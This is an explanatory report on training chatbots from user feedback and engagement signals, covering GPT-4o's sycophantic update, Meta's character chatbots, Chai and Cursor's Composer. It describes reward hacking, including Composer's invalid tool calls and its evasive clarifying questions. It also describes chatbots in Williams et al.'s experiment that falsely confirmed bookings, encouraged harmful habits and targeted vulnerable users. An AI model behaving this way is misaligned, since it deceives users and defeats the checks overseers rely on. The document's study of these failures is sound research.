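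Yet the extra goodbyes can explain very little of the rise in hearts. If a message with "bye" gets hearts at twice the average rate, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only about 2% to the total, while the aggressive version gained 28%. Most of the increase must therefore have come from other changes, probably the warmer tone. If a developer banned the word "bye", the most obvious sign of the problem would disappear, but nearly all of the increase in hearts would remain.

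The reward model's predictions also still tracked what users did. Its average prediction rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, and real hearts rose too, though by less. The assumption that more hearts mean better answers was weaker. Han and colleagues warn that the heart predictor, used alone, would mostly reward a positive tone. They suggest counting hearts only when an answer already scores well for helpfulness, but they did not test this.

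### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback and memory (details ChatGPT keeps from earlier conversations) and more recent training data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model to judge how it behaves, said that it "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. None of the company's launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI launched the model because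 of the users' reactions, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, add details from *New York Times* interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees said the version OpenAI launched, known internally as HH, stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to keep the conversation going and to praise the user. Three employees said this team had set up a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy. If so, people at the company had identified the problem as sycophancy before the launch, even if formal testing had not detected it.

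The events of the launch took less than a week:

- **Thursday, April 24:** OpenAI began releasing the update, and finished the next day.
- **Sunday, April 27:** After two days of monitoring, the company concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation.
- **Monday, April 28:** It began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

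Users had complained almost immediately. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe one who jokingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT answered that it had potential. OpenAI's account lists more serious faults, including validating people's doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

### What OpenAI says caused it

In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic. The company believes the combination weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It says the thumbs ratings likely amplified the shift, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory does so in general.

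OpenAI's account gives no weights and describes no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the thumbs ratings are a probable contributor. OpenAI does not present them as the only cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer internal conclusion, that the company had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

It's also unclear whether the use of ratings was new. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement published before the full account, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and mentions thumbs ratings as one of the ways the company teaches its models. The full account describes them as an additional reward signal that the update introduced. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way, such as to select training examples.

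The March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and the March version was one of them. If the thumbs reward first appeared in April, something else must have contributed to the flattery in March.

### How an added reward reverses a choice

As with the weak business plan earlier, the weights on different rewards can decide whether a candid or a flattering answer wins. OpenAI has not explained how it combines its rewards, but if it simply adds them, we can work out where the tipping point lies in an invented case. Suppose that a user shows the assistant a first novel. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.3 on predicted thumbs-up. A flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.7. If w is the weight on the thumbs score, the totals are

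candid = 0.8 + 0.3w

flattering = 0.5 + 0.7w.

The candid answer is ahead by 0.3 on the main reward and behind by 0.4 on thumbs, so the flattering answer wins once w is greater than 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75. The candid answer still leads by 0.3 on the main reward, but that lead no longer decides the result.

Several small additions can do the same. Suppose the developer gives the thumbs score a weight of only 0.4, and the candid answer wins by 0.92 to 0.78. The developer then tests a different signal alone, such as the predicted chance that the user returns tomorrow. If this signal scores the two answers exactly as the thumbs signal does, the candid answer wins again at a weight of 0.4. With both signals in the same update, the flattering answer wins by 1.06 to 1.04, even though each change passed its own test. OpenAI describes this kind of failure.

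The tipping point also differs from prompt to prompt. When the candid answer scores only 0.05 higher on the main reward, a thumbs weight of 0.125 is enough to reverse the choice. As a developer raises the weight, flattery should appear first where the answers score almost the same on the main reward, such as on questions about taste or personal decisions. A wrong answer to a math problem would lose far more on the main reward, which may be one reason a model can do well on math and coding tests while becoming more sycophantic.

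### How much users' feedback reveals

Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from ordinary users. Much of the recent work uses public collections of conversations, where feedback comes from users' follow-up messages rather than from buttons. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from one such collection, WildChat. About 82% contained no feedback on the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

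Praise is not always a good sign, either. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that the prompts behind praised answers were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused. In Chatbot Arena conversations, many prompts behind praised answers were attempts to get around the model's safety rules, and the praise encouraged it to continue. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would reward some of this compliance.

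Liu and colleagues focused on complaints. They had a stronger model rewrite answers to address users' objections, then used the rewritten answers for training. This improved results on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. They concluded that user feedback is useful for understanding people but noisy as a learning signal.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply that the feedback is good and the usual way of testing it is flawed. They asked models to revise faulty answers with and without the user's comment. On real conversations, a larger model resolved the user's complaint in 70% of cases without the comment and in 89% with it. For a smaller model, the rate rose from 26% to 53%.

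They then took the cases where only the revision that used the comment had fixed the problem, and asked an AI judge which of the two revisions was better, with ties allowed. The judge chose the corrected answer 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. A researcher who relied on such a judge would conclude that the feedback was worthless or even harmful.

The weak point is that Don-Yehiya and colleagues relied on another AI model to judge whether a problem had been fixed. Its judgments agreed well with those of human checkers on answers into which the researchers had inserted errors (0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but agreement was only 0.24 on the real conversations. The results with inserted errors are therefore more reliable, and they also show improvement. The larger model's success rate rose from 86.3% to 95.6%, and the smaller one's from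 42.7% to 77.9%.

These findings support written comments more than buttons. If a user asks for a database command to delete inactive accounts and the assistant writes one that deletes every account, the user can point out the missing condition in a comment, whereas a thumbs-down records only that the user was unhappy. However, Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether a comment helps to repair one answer, which is easier than training a model to answer other people better. Fewer than half of the comments they collected (47.9%) would apply to everyone who asked the same question. The rest reflected personal preferences, such as wanting a vegan version of a pasta recipe.

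### Filtering and correcting feedback

Peng and colleagues show that filtered feedback can train a good reward model. They discarded ambiguous messages and sorted the rest into four levels, from outright rejection to clear satisfaction, which left 186,000 examples. Their model scored 69.7% on a difficult test of whether a reward model prefers the correct answer even when a wrong one is better presented, while the best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. On another common test, however, it scored 86.0%, well below the best conventional score of 95.1%. With the same amount of data, feedback from ten times as many users gave better results, which supports Meta's argument for listening to more than a small group of annotators.

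The result depended heavily on a few corrections. Users often complain when a model rightly refuses a request, and Peng and colleagues corrected 572 such complaints, about 0.3% of the final data. With these corrections, the smaller of their two reward models preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer 90.4% of the time, compared with only 28.5% without them. But the corrections also made the reward model less reliable when the request was harmless. It then preferred the helpful answer 72% of the time, down from 97%.

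*CleanRM* (2026) explains why more likes and clicks would not solve this. As with Arena's votes, more data does not correct a bias that many people share. If 70% of users give a thumbs-down to justified refusals, a reward model that fits the data perfectly will predict 30% approval for them. Developers generally cannot tell from the noisy reactions alone how often people are wrong about each kind of answer, so *CleanRM* assumes that the developer also has a small set of trustworthy labels to calibrate against.

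### Harms that users do and don't notice

Ratings of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, suggest that people's approval is unreliable on personal matters too. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Three kinds of conversation each had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation: those that could leave a person with false beliefs, those in which the person handed moral judgments to the assistant, and those in which the person handed over important personal decisions.

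The ratings were lower when users noticed the harm. Conversations in which people had acted on the assistant's advice or sent a message it had written, often with signs of regret, received a much lower share of thumbs-up than average. Conversations in which people appeared to have adopted a false belief still received a higher share than average. Thumbs-down ratings can therefore help a developer find messages that users regret sending, but not conspiracy theories that users now believe.

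This evidence is observational. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more cautious answer. The people who rate conversations may also differ from other users. Severe cases were rare in ordinary use, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The study also doesn't test what a model would learn from such ratings, which other researchers have explored with simulated users.

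Sharma and colleagues tested a standard reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the assistant to take over a person's judgment, generated 32 answers to each and used the reward model to select among them. This barely changed the share of answers that took over the person's judgment. The reward model did not favor these answers as strongly as users' ratings would suggest, but it offered no real protection against them.

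### What the companies did next

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says that after the GPT-4o episode the company "changed how we use feedback" and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. It does not say what changed. The company still pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it regards as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report released three days later, is more specific. OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, GPT-5's main model had a sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. These are large improvements, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it used a different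 grader for these measurements than for training. If not, the figures may exclude flattery that the grader can't detect.

Meta became more cautious about using reactions as a direct reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that Meta uses models to predict users' reactions to its character chatbots, but uses these predictions only to help rank sample answers, partly because people tend to click thumbs-up as a conversation ends.

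OpenAI still trains on some of its users' reactions. GPT-5 includes a router, a program that decides whether a fast model or a slower, more careful one should answer each message. OpenAI continuously trains the router on when users switch models themselves, how often they prefer each response, and how often the answers are correct. This training can teach the router to send people to whichever model they like more, though it can't make either model more flattering.

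## Retention, conversation length and accepted work as training rewards

A heart or a thumbs-up rates a single message, but few people ever click one. Companies can record other things about every user, such as whether the person returns the next month, how long a conversation lasts, and whether a programmer keeps the code an assistant wrote. These records are often closer to what a business wants, but they are harder to turn into a training reward.

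### Why these signals are hard to learn from

To train on 30-day retention, a developer has to wait 30 days for a result and keep each user on the same model throughout. A company that launches a new version every month wouldn't learn how well a version had retained users until it was about to replace that version.

Month-long retention is weak evidence about any one answer. Someone who exchanges 200 messages with a chatbot in a month and then comes back produces a single positive signal for all 200. Differences between models are also hard to detect. If a better model raised the share of new users who stay for a month from 20% to 21%, an A/B test would need roughly 25,000 users per version to detect the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards.

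Many things besides the answers affect what users do. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, deliberately slowed a chatbot's replies. One extra second shortened conversations by 3%, and two seconds by 6%. Outside influences such as a school holiday largely cancel out in an A/B test because they affect both groups, but they don't when a developer tries to attribute one person's return to one reply.

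*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with recommending videos and products. Reinforcement learning needs to compare several actions from the same starting point, but showing a person one video changes how they will react to the next. An assistant can likewise write four answers to a message, but the user reads only one. Li and colleagues train a model to predict how each user would react to every candidate. This lets the developer compare candidates fairly, but the developer is again training on predicted reactions.

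Conversation length can also reflect the assistant's failure rather than the user's interest. Someone who needs twelve messages to get a recipe because the assistant keeps forgetting a nut allergy scores six times as high on message count as someone who gets it in two.

Developers disagree about which measure is the goal and which is the proxy. Irvine and colleagues use conversation length as a quick stand-in for retention, which they believe companies ultimately want to improve. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), another paper on chatbots for entertainment, warns that retention may not match "the metrics that are of true interest" and measures time spent instead.

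### Chai's experiment in 2023

Irvine and colleagues ran their tests on Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The chatbot was GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. Chai had trained it further on novels, because ordinary dialogue data made it bland.

The researchers then kept the chatbot unchanged and had it write four replies to each message. A small reward model scored the replies, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one. This is a milder use of a reward than reinforcement learning, because the chatbot could have written any of these replies without the reward model.

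To train the reward model, they used what people had done next in past conversations. One version predicted whether the user would send at least two more messages. Another predicted whether the user would leave the reply alone instead of pressing the button for a different one. A combined version predicted both together. Each version got its own group of new users, and the researchers compared these groups over 30 days with a group whose chatbot had no reward model:

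| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures are relative. If 10 in 100 people would normally have stayed, a 30.3% increase means 13 did. Each figure has a stated error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the gap between the last two rows may be due to chance.

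The version that lengthened conversations the most did the least for retention. This undercuts the paper's summary, in which an increase of up to 70% in conversation length "translates to" a rise of more than 30% in retention. The version with that rise in retention lengthened conversations by only 16.8%. Perhaps a reply bad enough to reject puts people off the app altogether, while a reply that invites an answer only keeps them for another few minutes.

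Results with star ratings also suggest that avoiding bad replies matters more than seeking the best ones. Chai's users gave the maximum of four stars 84% of the time. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length (+1.2%, with an error of 2.5 points). A model that predicted ratings of at least two stars lengthened conversations by about 9%, and one that predicted at least three stars lengthened them by about 10%.

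Irvine and colleagues consider entertainment the whole purpose of such a chatbot, and they did not test whether talking to it longer made people better off.

### Meta's character chatbots

*CharacterFlywheel* is a much larger study of engagement, covering 15 versions of the model behind the characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built the first seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight between August 2024 and spring 2025. All 15 started from Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters.

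For each version, Meta sampled recent conversations and paid annotators to choose the more engaging of two replies. It trained a preference model to predict these choices, then used the model to select replies for the chatbot to imitate and later as a reward in reinforcement learning. Meta then compared the new version with the current one in a seven-day A/B test. It therefore trained mostly on what annotators found engaging and used real engagement to judge the result.

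The A/B tests used two measures:

breadth = average, over all users, of (days active / days in the test)

depth = total activity / number of users who were active at all.

The paper doesn't define "activity" for the depth measure, but its statistical appendix mentions a user's "total sends", which suggests a count of messages.

Depth can mislead because it leaves out people who never show up. Suppose 50 people in the comparison group send 20 messages each, for a depth of 20. In the group with a new model, 50 people also send 20 messages each, and ten people who would otherwise have sent none send two each. Depth falls to 17 (1,020 messages divided by 60 people), although nobody wrote less.

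The table gives results for the eight public versions. The last two columns show how often the preference model scored each new version's replies above the previous version's, first on conversations with the public and then on conversations with Meta's own testers and contractors.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Preferred on public conversations | Preferred on internal conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
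| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Meta reports that seven of the eight versions improved engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. A different seven improved on each measure, because version 8 lost a little breadth and version 12 lost depth. The record is still strong, since six versions improved on both measures and four of those (10, 11, 13 and 14) did so by more than the margin of error on each.

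Some of the gains came from pictures rather than training on text. Version 9 let people ask a character for pictures, and this alone raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version, about as much as the whole update did. In version 10, the chatbot began sending pictures without being asked, and the paper describes this as the main reason for that version's gain.

### What happened to other abilities

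By version 7, the chatbot scored lower than the original Llama model on all eight standard tests in the paper's comparison. The largest losses were in programming (from 86.0% to 66.6% on the MBPP test) and competition mathematics (from 68.0% to 50.5%). On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, its score fell from 83.6% to 79.5%.

Version 7 came before the public launch, so large-scale user data can't have caused these losses. Specializing in social chat is a likelier cause. The later versions, which did learn from public conversations, had mixed results. By version 14, the MMLU score had recovered to 84.5% and mathematics had partly recovered to 58.7%, but programming had fallen further, to 55.8%.

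The chatbot also became much better at staying in character. The share of its replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8.

### What Meta rewarded in version 12

Version 12's 70.7% comes from the preference model, which had learned from annotators' choices, and isn't a vote by users. By its scores, version 12 was the biggest improvement on public conversations of any release, yet breadth stayed flat and depth fell. The fall was small, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −5.6% to −0.2%. New casual users could explain the fall in the example above, but not here, because breadth didn't rise.

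*CharacterFlywheel* does not specify the exact reward used to train version 12. In its general method, the reward comes mainly from the preference model, with smaller contributions from models that predict users' behavior. The paper attributes the failure to overfitting: the chatbot had learned to satisfy the reward model in ways that did not carry over to real use. It later cites the "failure of the V12 experiment" as one reason for no longer using predictions of users' behavior directly in reinforcement learning. This suggests that version 12's reward included such predictions, but the paper doesn't confirm this or give their weight.

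Version 12 is therefore good evidence that a chatbot can learn to score higher on a reward model without becoming more engaging, but weak evidence that user signals caused this. It is also unclear what changed in the replies. The paper mentions "aggressive emoji usage", but its table shows emojis in 16.7% of version 12's replies, compared with 27.8% of version 1's.

Meta has since aimed to keep these win rates below 65%, although versions 11 and 14 exceeded this on public conversations and did well. Unlike them, version 12 got a worse score from the preference model than its predecessor on internal conversations.

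### Four biases in predicted reactions

Meta tried predicting several reactions, including hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. It found four biases that made these predictions easy to exploit.

Delayed feedback is users' tendency to save a thumbs-up for the final answer. Someone who asks for a gift idea may get a sensible question about the budget, answer it without clicking anything, and then give a thumbs-up to the suggestion that follows. A model trained on those clicks undervalues such questions and favors long answers that skip them.

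The paper's "ending bias" is the thumbs-up version of the goodbye problem with hearts.

Some kinds of conversation also attract more positive reactions than others, regardless of the quality of the replies. If people liked 3% of messages in romantic role-play and 1% in requests for pictures, a model could predict likes fairly well just by recognizing romance. A user who has been delighted for ten messages will probably like the eleventh, so the model can predict that like from the user's earlier mood and largely ignore the reply it is supposed to score.

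These last two biases should do less damage when a developer compares several replies to the same message, because the topic and the earlier mood are the same for all of them. They become dangerous if a reply can change the topic, because a character can then turn a chat about homework into a flirtation, which is a category that gets more likes.

The paper describes the biases but gives no figures, and the first two concern thumbs-up in particular. It offers no specific evidence against predicting whether the user will continue. Meta kept two predictions for ranking sample replies, this one and thumbs-up.

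In another experiment, Meta removed every emoji from the text that the reward model saw, so that it could not reward them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during 120 steps of reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute this to the chatbot's tendency to copy the style of earlier messages in a conversation. Real conversations can therefore pass on bad habits that the reward does not encourage, even when a developer uses the conversations only as prompts.

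### Cursor's five-hour training cycle

A programmer gives more specific feedback by keeping an assistant's code than by continuing to chat. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in assistant, trains on signals like kept code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explained the method in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* in March 2026.

Cursor releases a version of its model, Composer, and collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from people's use of it. It converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model and checks the result on its own tests. If it finds no serious decline, it releases the new version. The cycle can be completed in about five hours because users typically respond to a suggested edit within an hour. The reactions therefore mostly concern the version in training, rather than an older one that behaves differently.

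In an A/B test, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in people's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The new model also responded 10.3% faster. Since Chai's users talked less when they had to wait, some of Cursor's improvement may come from speed rather than better code.

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking. One involved tool calls, the commands Composer issues to, for example, open a file or run a program. Cursor had been discarding training examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer received no penalty for them. Training then made invalid calls more common on tasks where Composer was likely to fail.

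In the other case, part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so Composer could avoid a possible penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky edit.

Suppose a good edit earns 1 point, a bad one loses 1, and a broken call or a question earns nothing. On a task where the model succeeds one time in five, attempting the edit earns −0.6 on average (0.2 − 0.8), so a broken call or a question scores better. With these invented numbers, editing would become worthwhile again once the chance of success passed one half. Cursor says that a quirk in its real reward function kept the incentive from ever reversing in this way, so the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply if nobody had stepped in.

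Cursor now counts broken calls as failures and has changed the reward for edits to stop the decline. It still wants Composer to ask when a request is truly unclear.

### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues concede that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model learns from live use, because the model can exploit flaws in any part of the system that collects and processes the data. But they argue that hacking is also harder for the model to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulated task gets a higher score, while real users want their work done and will object, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

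That last claim is true by definition, and reward hacking happens precisely when the reward doesn't capture what users want. The rest of the argument has some support. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that models can sometimes distinguish simulated environments from real ones and learn tricks that work only in simulation. Training on real work removes the difference between the training environment and the real one.

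But the company's examples don't show users exposing the hacks. Cursor says it caught the excess of clarifying questions "through monitoring", and doesn't mention complaints. Developers can also catch cheating in simulations. Cursor's *Composer 2.5*, a post about a later model, reports unexpected reward hacking on artificial programming tasks that had no users.

A hack can also make users less critical. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how clarifying questions affect the way people check an answer. They asked 180 people to make everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or an apartment, with an assistant's help. For half of the participants, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before answering. Everyone saw three answers, two of which broke a requirement the participant had been given, such as a budget limit.

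| | No questions first | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Answers that led to a follow-up request | 54% | 40% |

After the assistant asked questions, people accepted more answers, both correct and faulty. The gap between the two acceptance rates stayed about the same (22 and 24 percentage points), so people had become less demanding but no worse at telling correct answers from faulty ones. They accepted 60% of faulty answers when the mistake was close to something the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. They also reported less need to double-check.

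Some of the extra acceptance was deserved, because the answers reflected the preferences people had just stated. But both groups saw the same number of planted errors, and a developer who looked only at acceptance and follow-ups would have concluded that the questions made the assistant much better. The two measures Cursor reported are close to these.

These results may not carry over to programming. Zheng and colleagues used carefully chosen questions that participants found useful, whereas Composer's questions were often a way to avoid work. A programmer can also check an answer by running the code, while someone choosing an apartment has to compare the answer with the brief. Cursor's argument therefore seems right about hacks that leave users without the code they asked for, because they will notice. It is much weaker for code that runs but contains a security flaw, because a satisfied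 programmer may keep that code for months.

Cursor expects its assistants to take on longer tasks, with users checking in every few hours or less often. It hopes that feedback, though rarer, will be clearer because people will be judging a finished result. The feedback may well be clearer, but a longer task also gives the user more work to check at once.

### Opposite effects of heart and length rewards

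Each of these signals misses something different, and they don't all reward the same behavior. Suppose an assistant has just finished a packing list and the user says thanks. "Enjoy your trip!" may well earn a heart, but a reward for continued conversation would count it as a failure because the user leaves. "Shall we plan your meals too?" is more likely to get a reply. In Chai's earliest tests, any further message counted as success, so even "no, thanks" would have earned credit.

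The evidence is stronger for hearts than for conversation length. Meta found that training on hearts produced unwanted goodbyes, but nobody has published a matching experiment that trained the same assistant on conversation length. Irvine and colleagues showed that selecting replies likely to keep users talking makes conversations longer, but they didn't report what those replies contained.

Clarifying questions show a similar conflict between signals:

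| Signal | Effect on endings | Effect on clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Heart or thumbs-up | Too many goodbyes (observed) | Too few, because people click on the final answer (observed by Meta in its reward models) |
| Continued conversation | Too many invitations to reply (expected) | Too many, because a question calls for a reply (expected) |
| Accepted edits | No obvious effect | Too many, because a question avoided a penalty (observed at Cursor) |

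Combining hearts and conversation length as rewards could cancel their opposing effects on goodbyes, which one reward favors and the other discourages. It wouldn't help with a fault that both favor, and emotional warmth may be one. Meta's chatbots became more cheerful when trained on hearts, and warmth is also associated with longer conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyzed chat logs from heavy chatbot users, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages.

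That is a correlation, and people who want a romance may have come for a long talk. But whether or not romantic messages lengthen conversations, a reward model trained to predict length would give them a high score, and training on that score would make them more common.

### Closing lines that ask for another reply

If companies were rewarding conversation length, the effect might appear in the last line of an answer. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines "engagement hooks" as tactics that extend a conversation, encourage return visits or foster emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for. Hooks are one of nine kinds of behavior in its test of 26 models, which uses opening messages based on real conversations with ChatGPT. Across all nine, failure rates ranged from 67.3% of checks for xAI's Grok-3 to 13.8% for Grok-4.7, released 19 months later. The most common failures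 mostly involve other behavior, such as flattery, so these totals don't measure how often models use hooks.

*Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a post by a researcher about to join the safety organization Apollo Research, examines how models end their answers. In March 2026, ChatGPT users complained that answers were ending with teasers. An invented example is "There's one raking mistake that ruins most lawns. Want to know what it is?" The researcher asked eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic a sample of standard test questions, without a system prompt, and had another model classify the answers.

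The classifier flagged three of the 864 answers as ending with a teaser, but the researcher checked them and found that none did. OpenAI's models also gave no teasers in 450 answers to "How can I rake my yard?", a question that had often produced them on the ChatGPT website. The teasers also seemed to have appeared in several models at once and disappeared from all of them by March 17. The researcher concludes that they came from a change to ChatGPT's system prompt, not from reinforcement learning.

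The timing supports this, since retraining several models at once would be slow and a system prompt takes minutes to edit. But as the post acknowledges, training could have made the models prone to producing teasers when a prompt encouraged them.

Plain offers of further work were common even without a system prompt. They ended about 6% of answers from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, 16–18% from three Claude models, and 57% and 71% from two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 nano and mini. An offer to turn a list into a table can be helpful, so these figures don't measure manipulation. They show that companies' choices make a large difference, but not whether that difference came from a reward for engagement, the annotators' guidelines or the examples the model imitated.

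Whether a closing question prolongs a conversation probably depends on what it asks. In *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026), users generally wrote more and explored more after chatbot replies that contained a curious question than after similar replies that didn't, although the results varied between datasets. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, questions asked before the answer led to fewer requests afterwards. Those questions settled something the assistant needed to know, whereas a closing question often opens a new topic.

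Some users notice when chatbots try to prolong a conversation. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), an interview study on using chatbots for mental health support, one participant compared the questions at the end of every chat to the ways social media encourages engagement. Another had told a chatbot to stop asking questions, but it still had the last word. A third said that learning how chatbots keep people talking had begun to push them away from such apps. A few interviews can't show how common these reactions are, but they suggest one way that conversation length and retention could diverge, as they did at Chai. Telling a chatbot to stop asking questions makes the conversation longer, but a user who does so may not come back.

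## When the reward favours manipulating the user

When users rate advice given to them, the advice can change what they believe, feel and do before they rate it, so an assistant can also raise its reward by influencing the user. Suppose someone asks whether to lend their savings to a friend. A flattering assistant gives whichever answer the person seems to want. A manipulative one might persuade them to make the choice that will leave them happiest when they rate the answer, or omit a fact that would upset them. Training rewards flattery, manipulation and honest help equally if they earn the same rating.

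### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training would find such routes. They began with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and used language models to play the users. They wrote four settings, with about 128,000 different opening situations:

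| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to give in to a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit and leave out its consequences |
| Bookings | Wants a flight, table or ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Claim the booking had worked, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on actions | Is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Play down the risks, so that more users went ahead |
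| Politics | Asks a question that reveals their political views | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

In each round, the chatbot talked with simulated users for one or two exchanges, and the model playing the user rated its answers from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to respond more like it had in the first group and less like it had in the second, then repeated the process with the new version until ratings stopped rising.

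Before this training, the chatbot behaved well apart from some poor advice on risky actions and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, an invented pharmacist wondered about selling her employer's medicines to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her on how to hide it.

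The bookings setting is the clearest case of deception. Users couldn't see the error message, so the assistant got a good rating for falsely confirming a booking and would not have got one for reporting the failure. Even careful users can reward an assistant for work it never finished if they can't see what it did.

### Targeting 2% of users

Many real people would object to a chatbot that encouraged their gambling, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population of simulated users. Each user had a profile, similar to the notes a chatbot's memory feature might keep. Some profiles described people who were gullible or depended too heavily on the chatbot, and these users rewarded encouragement. The rest described independent people, who preferred sound advice.

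Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while advising the others properly. An example with invented ratings shows why training would favor this:

| What the chatbot does | Rating from vulnerable users (2%) | Rating from everyone else (98%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 5 | 7 | 6.96 |
| Encourages everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
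| Encourages only vulnerable users | 9 | 7 | 7.04 |

Targeting has the best average, but only by 0.08 points. A company tracking the average would see a slight improvement, and an employee who read 50 at random would expect to find one bad conversation.

The selection step may also have given this small group more influence. The chatbot learned to imitate the highest-rated sixteenth (6.25%) of conversations, so if vulnerable users gave the highest ratings, 2% of users could supply almost a third of the examples.

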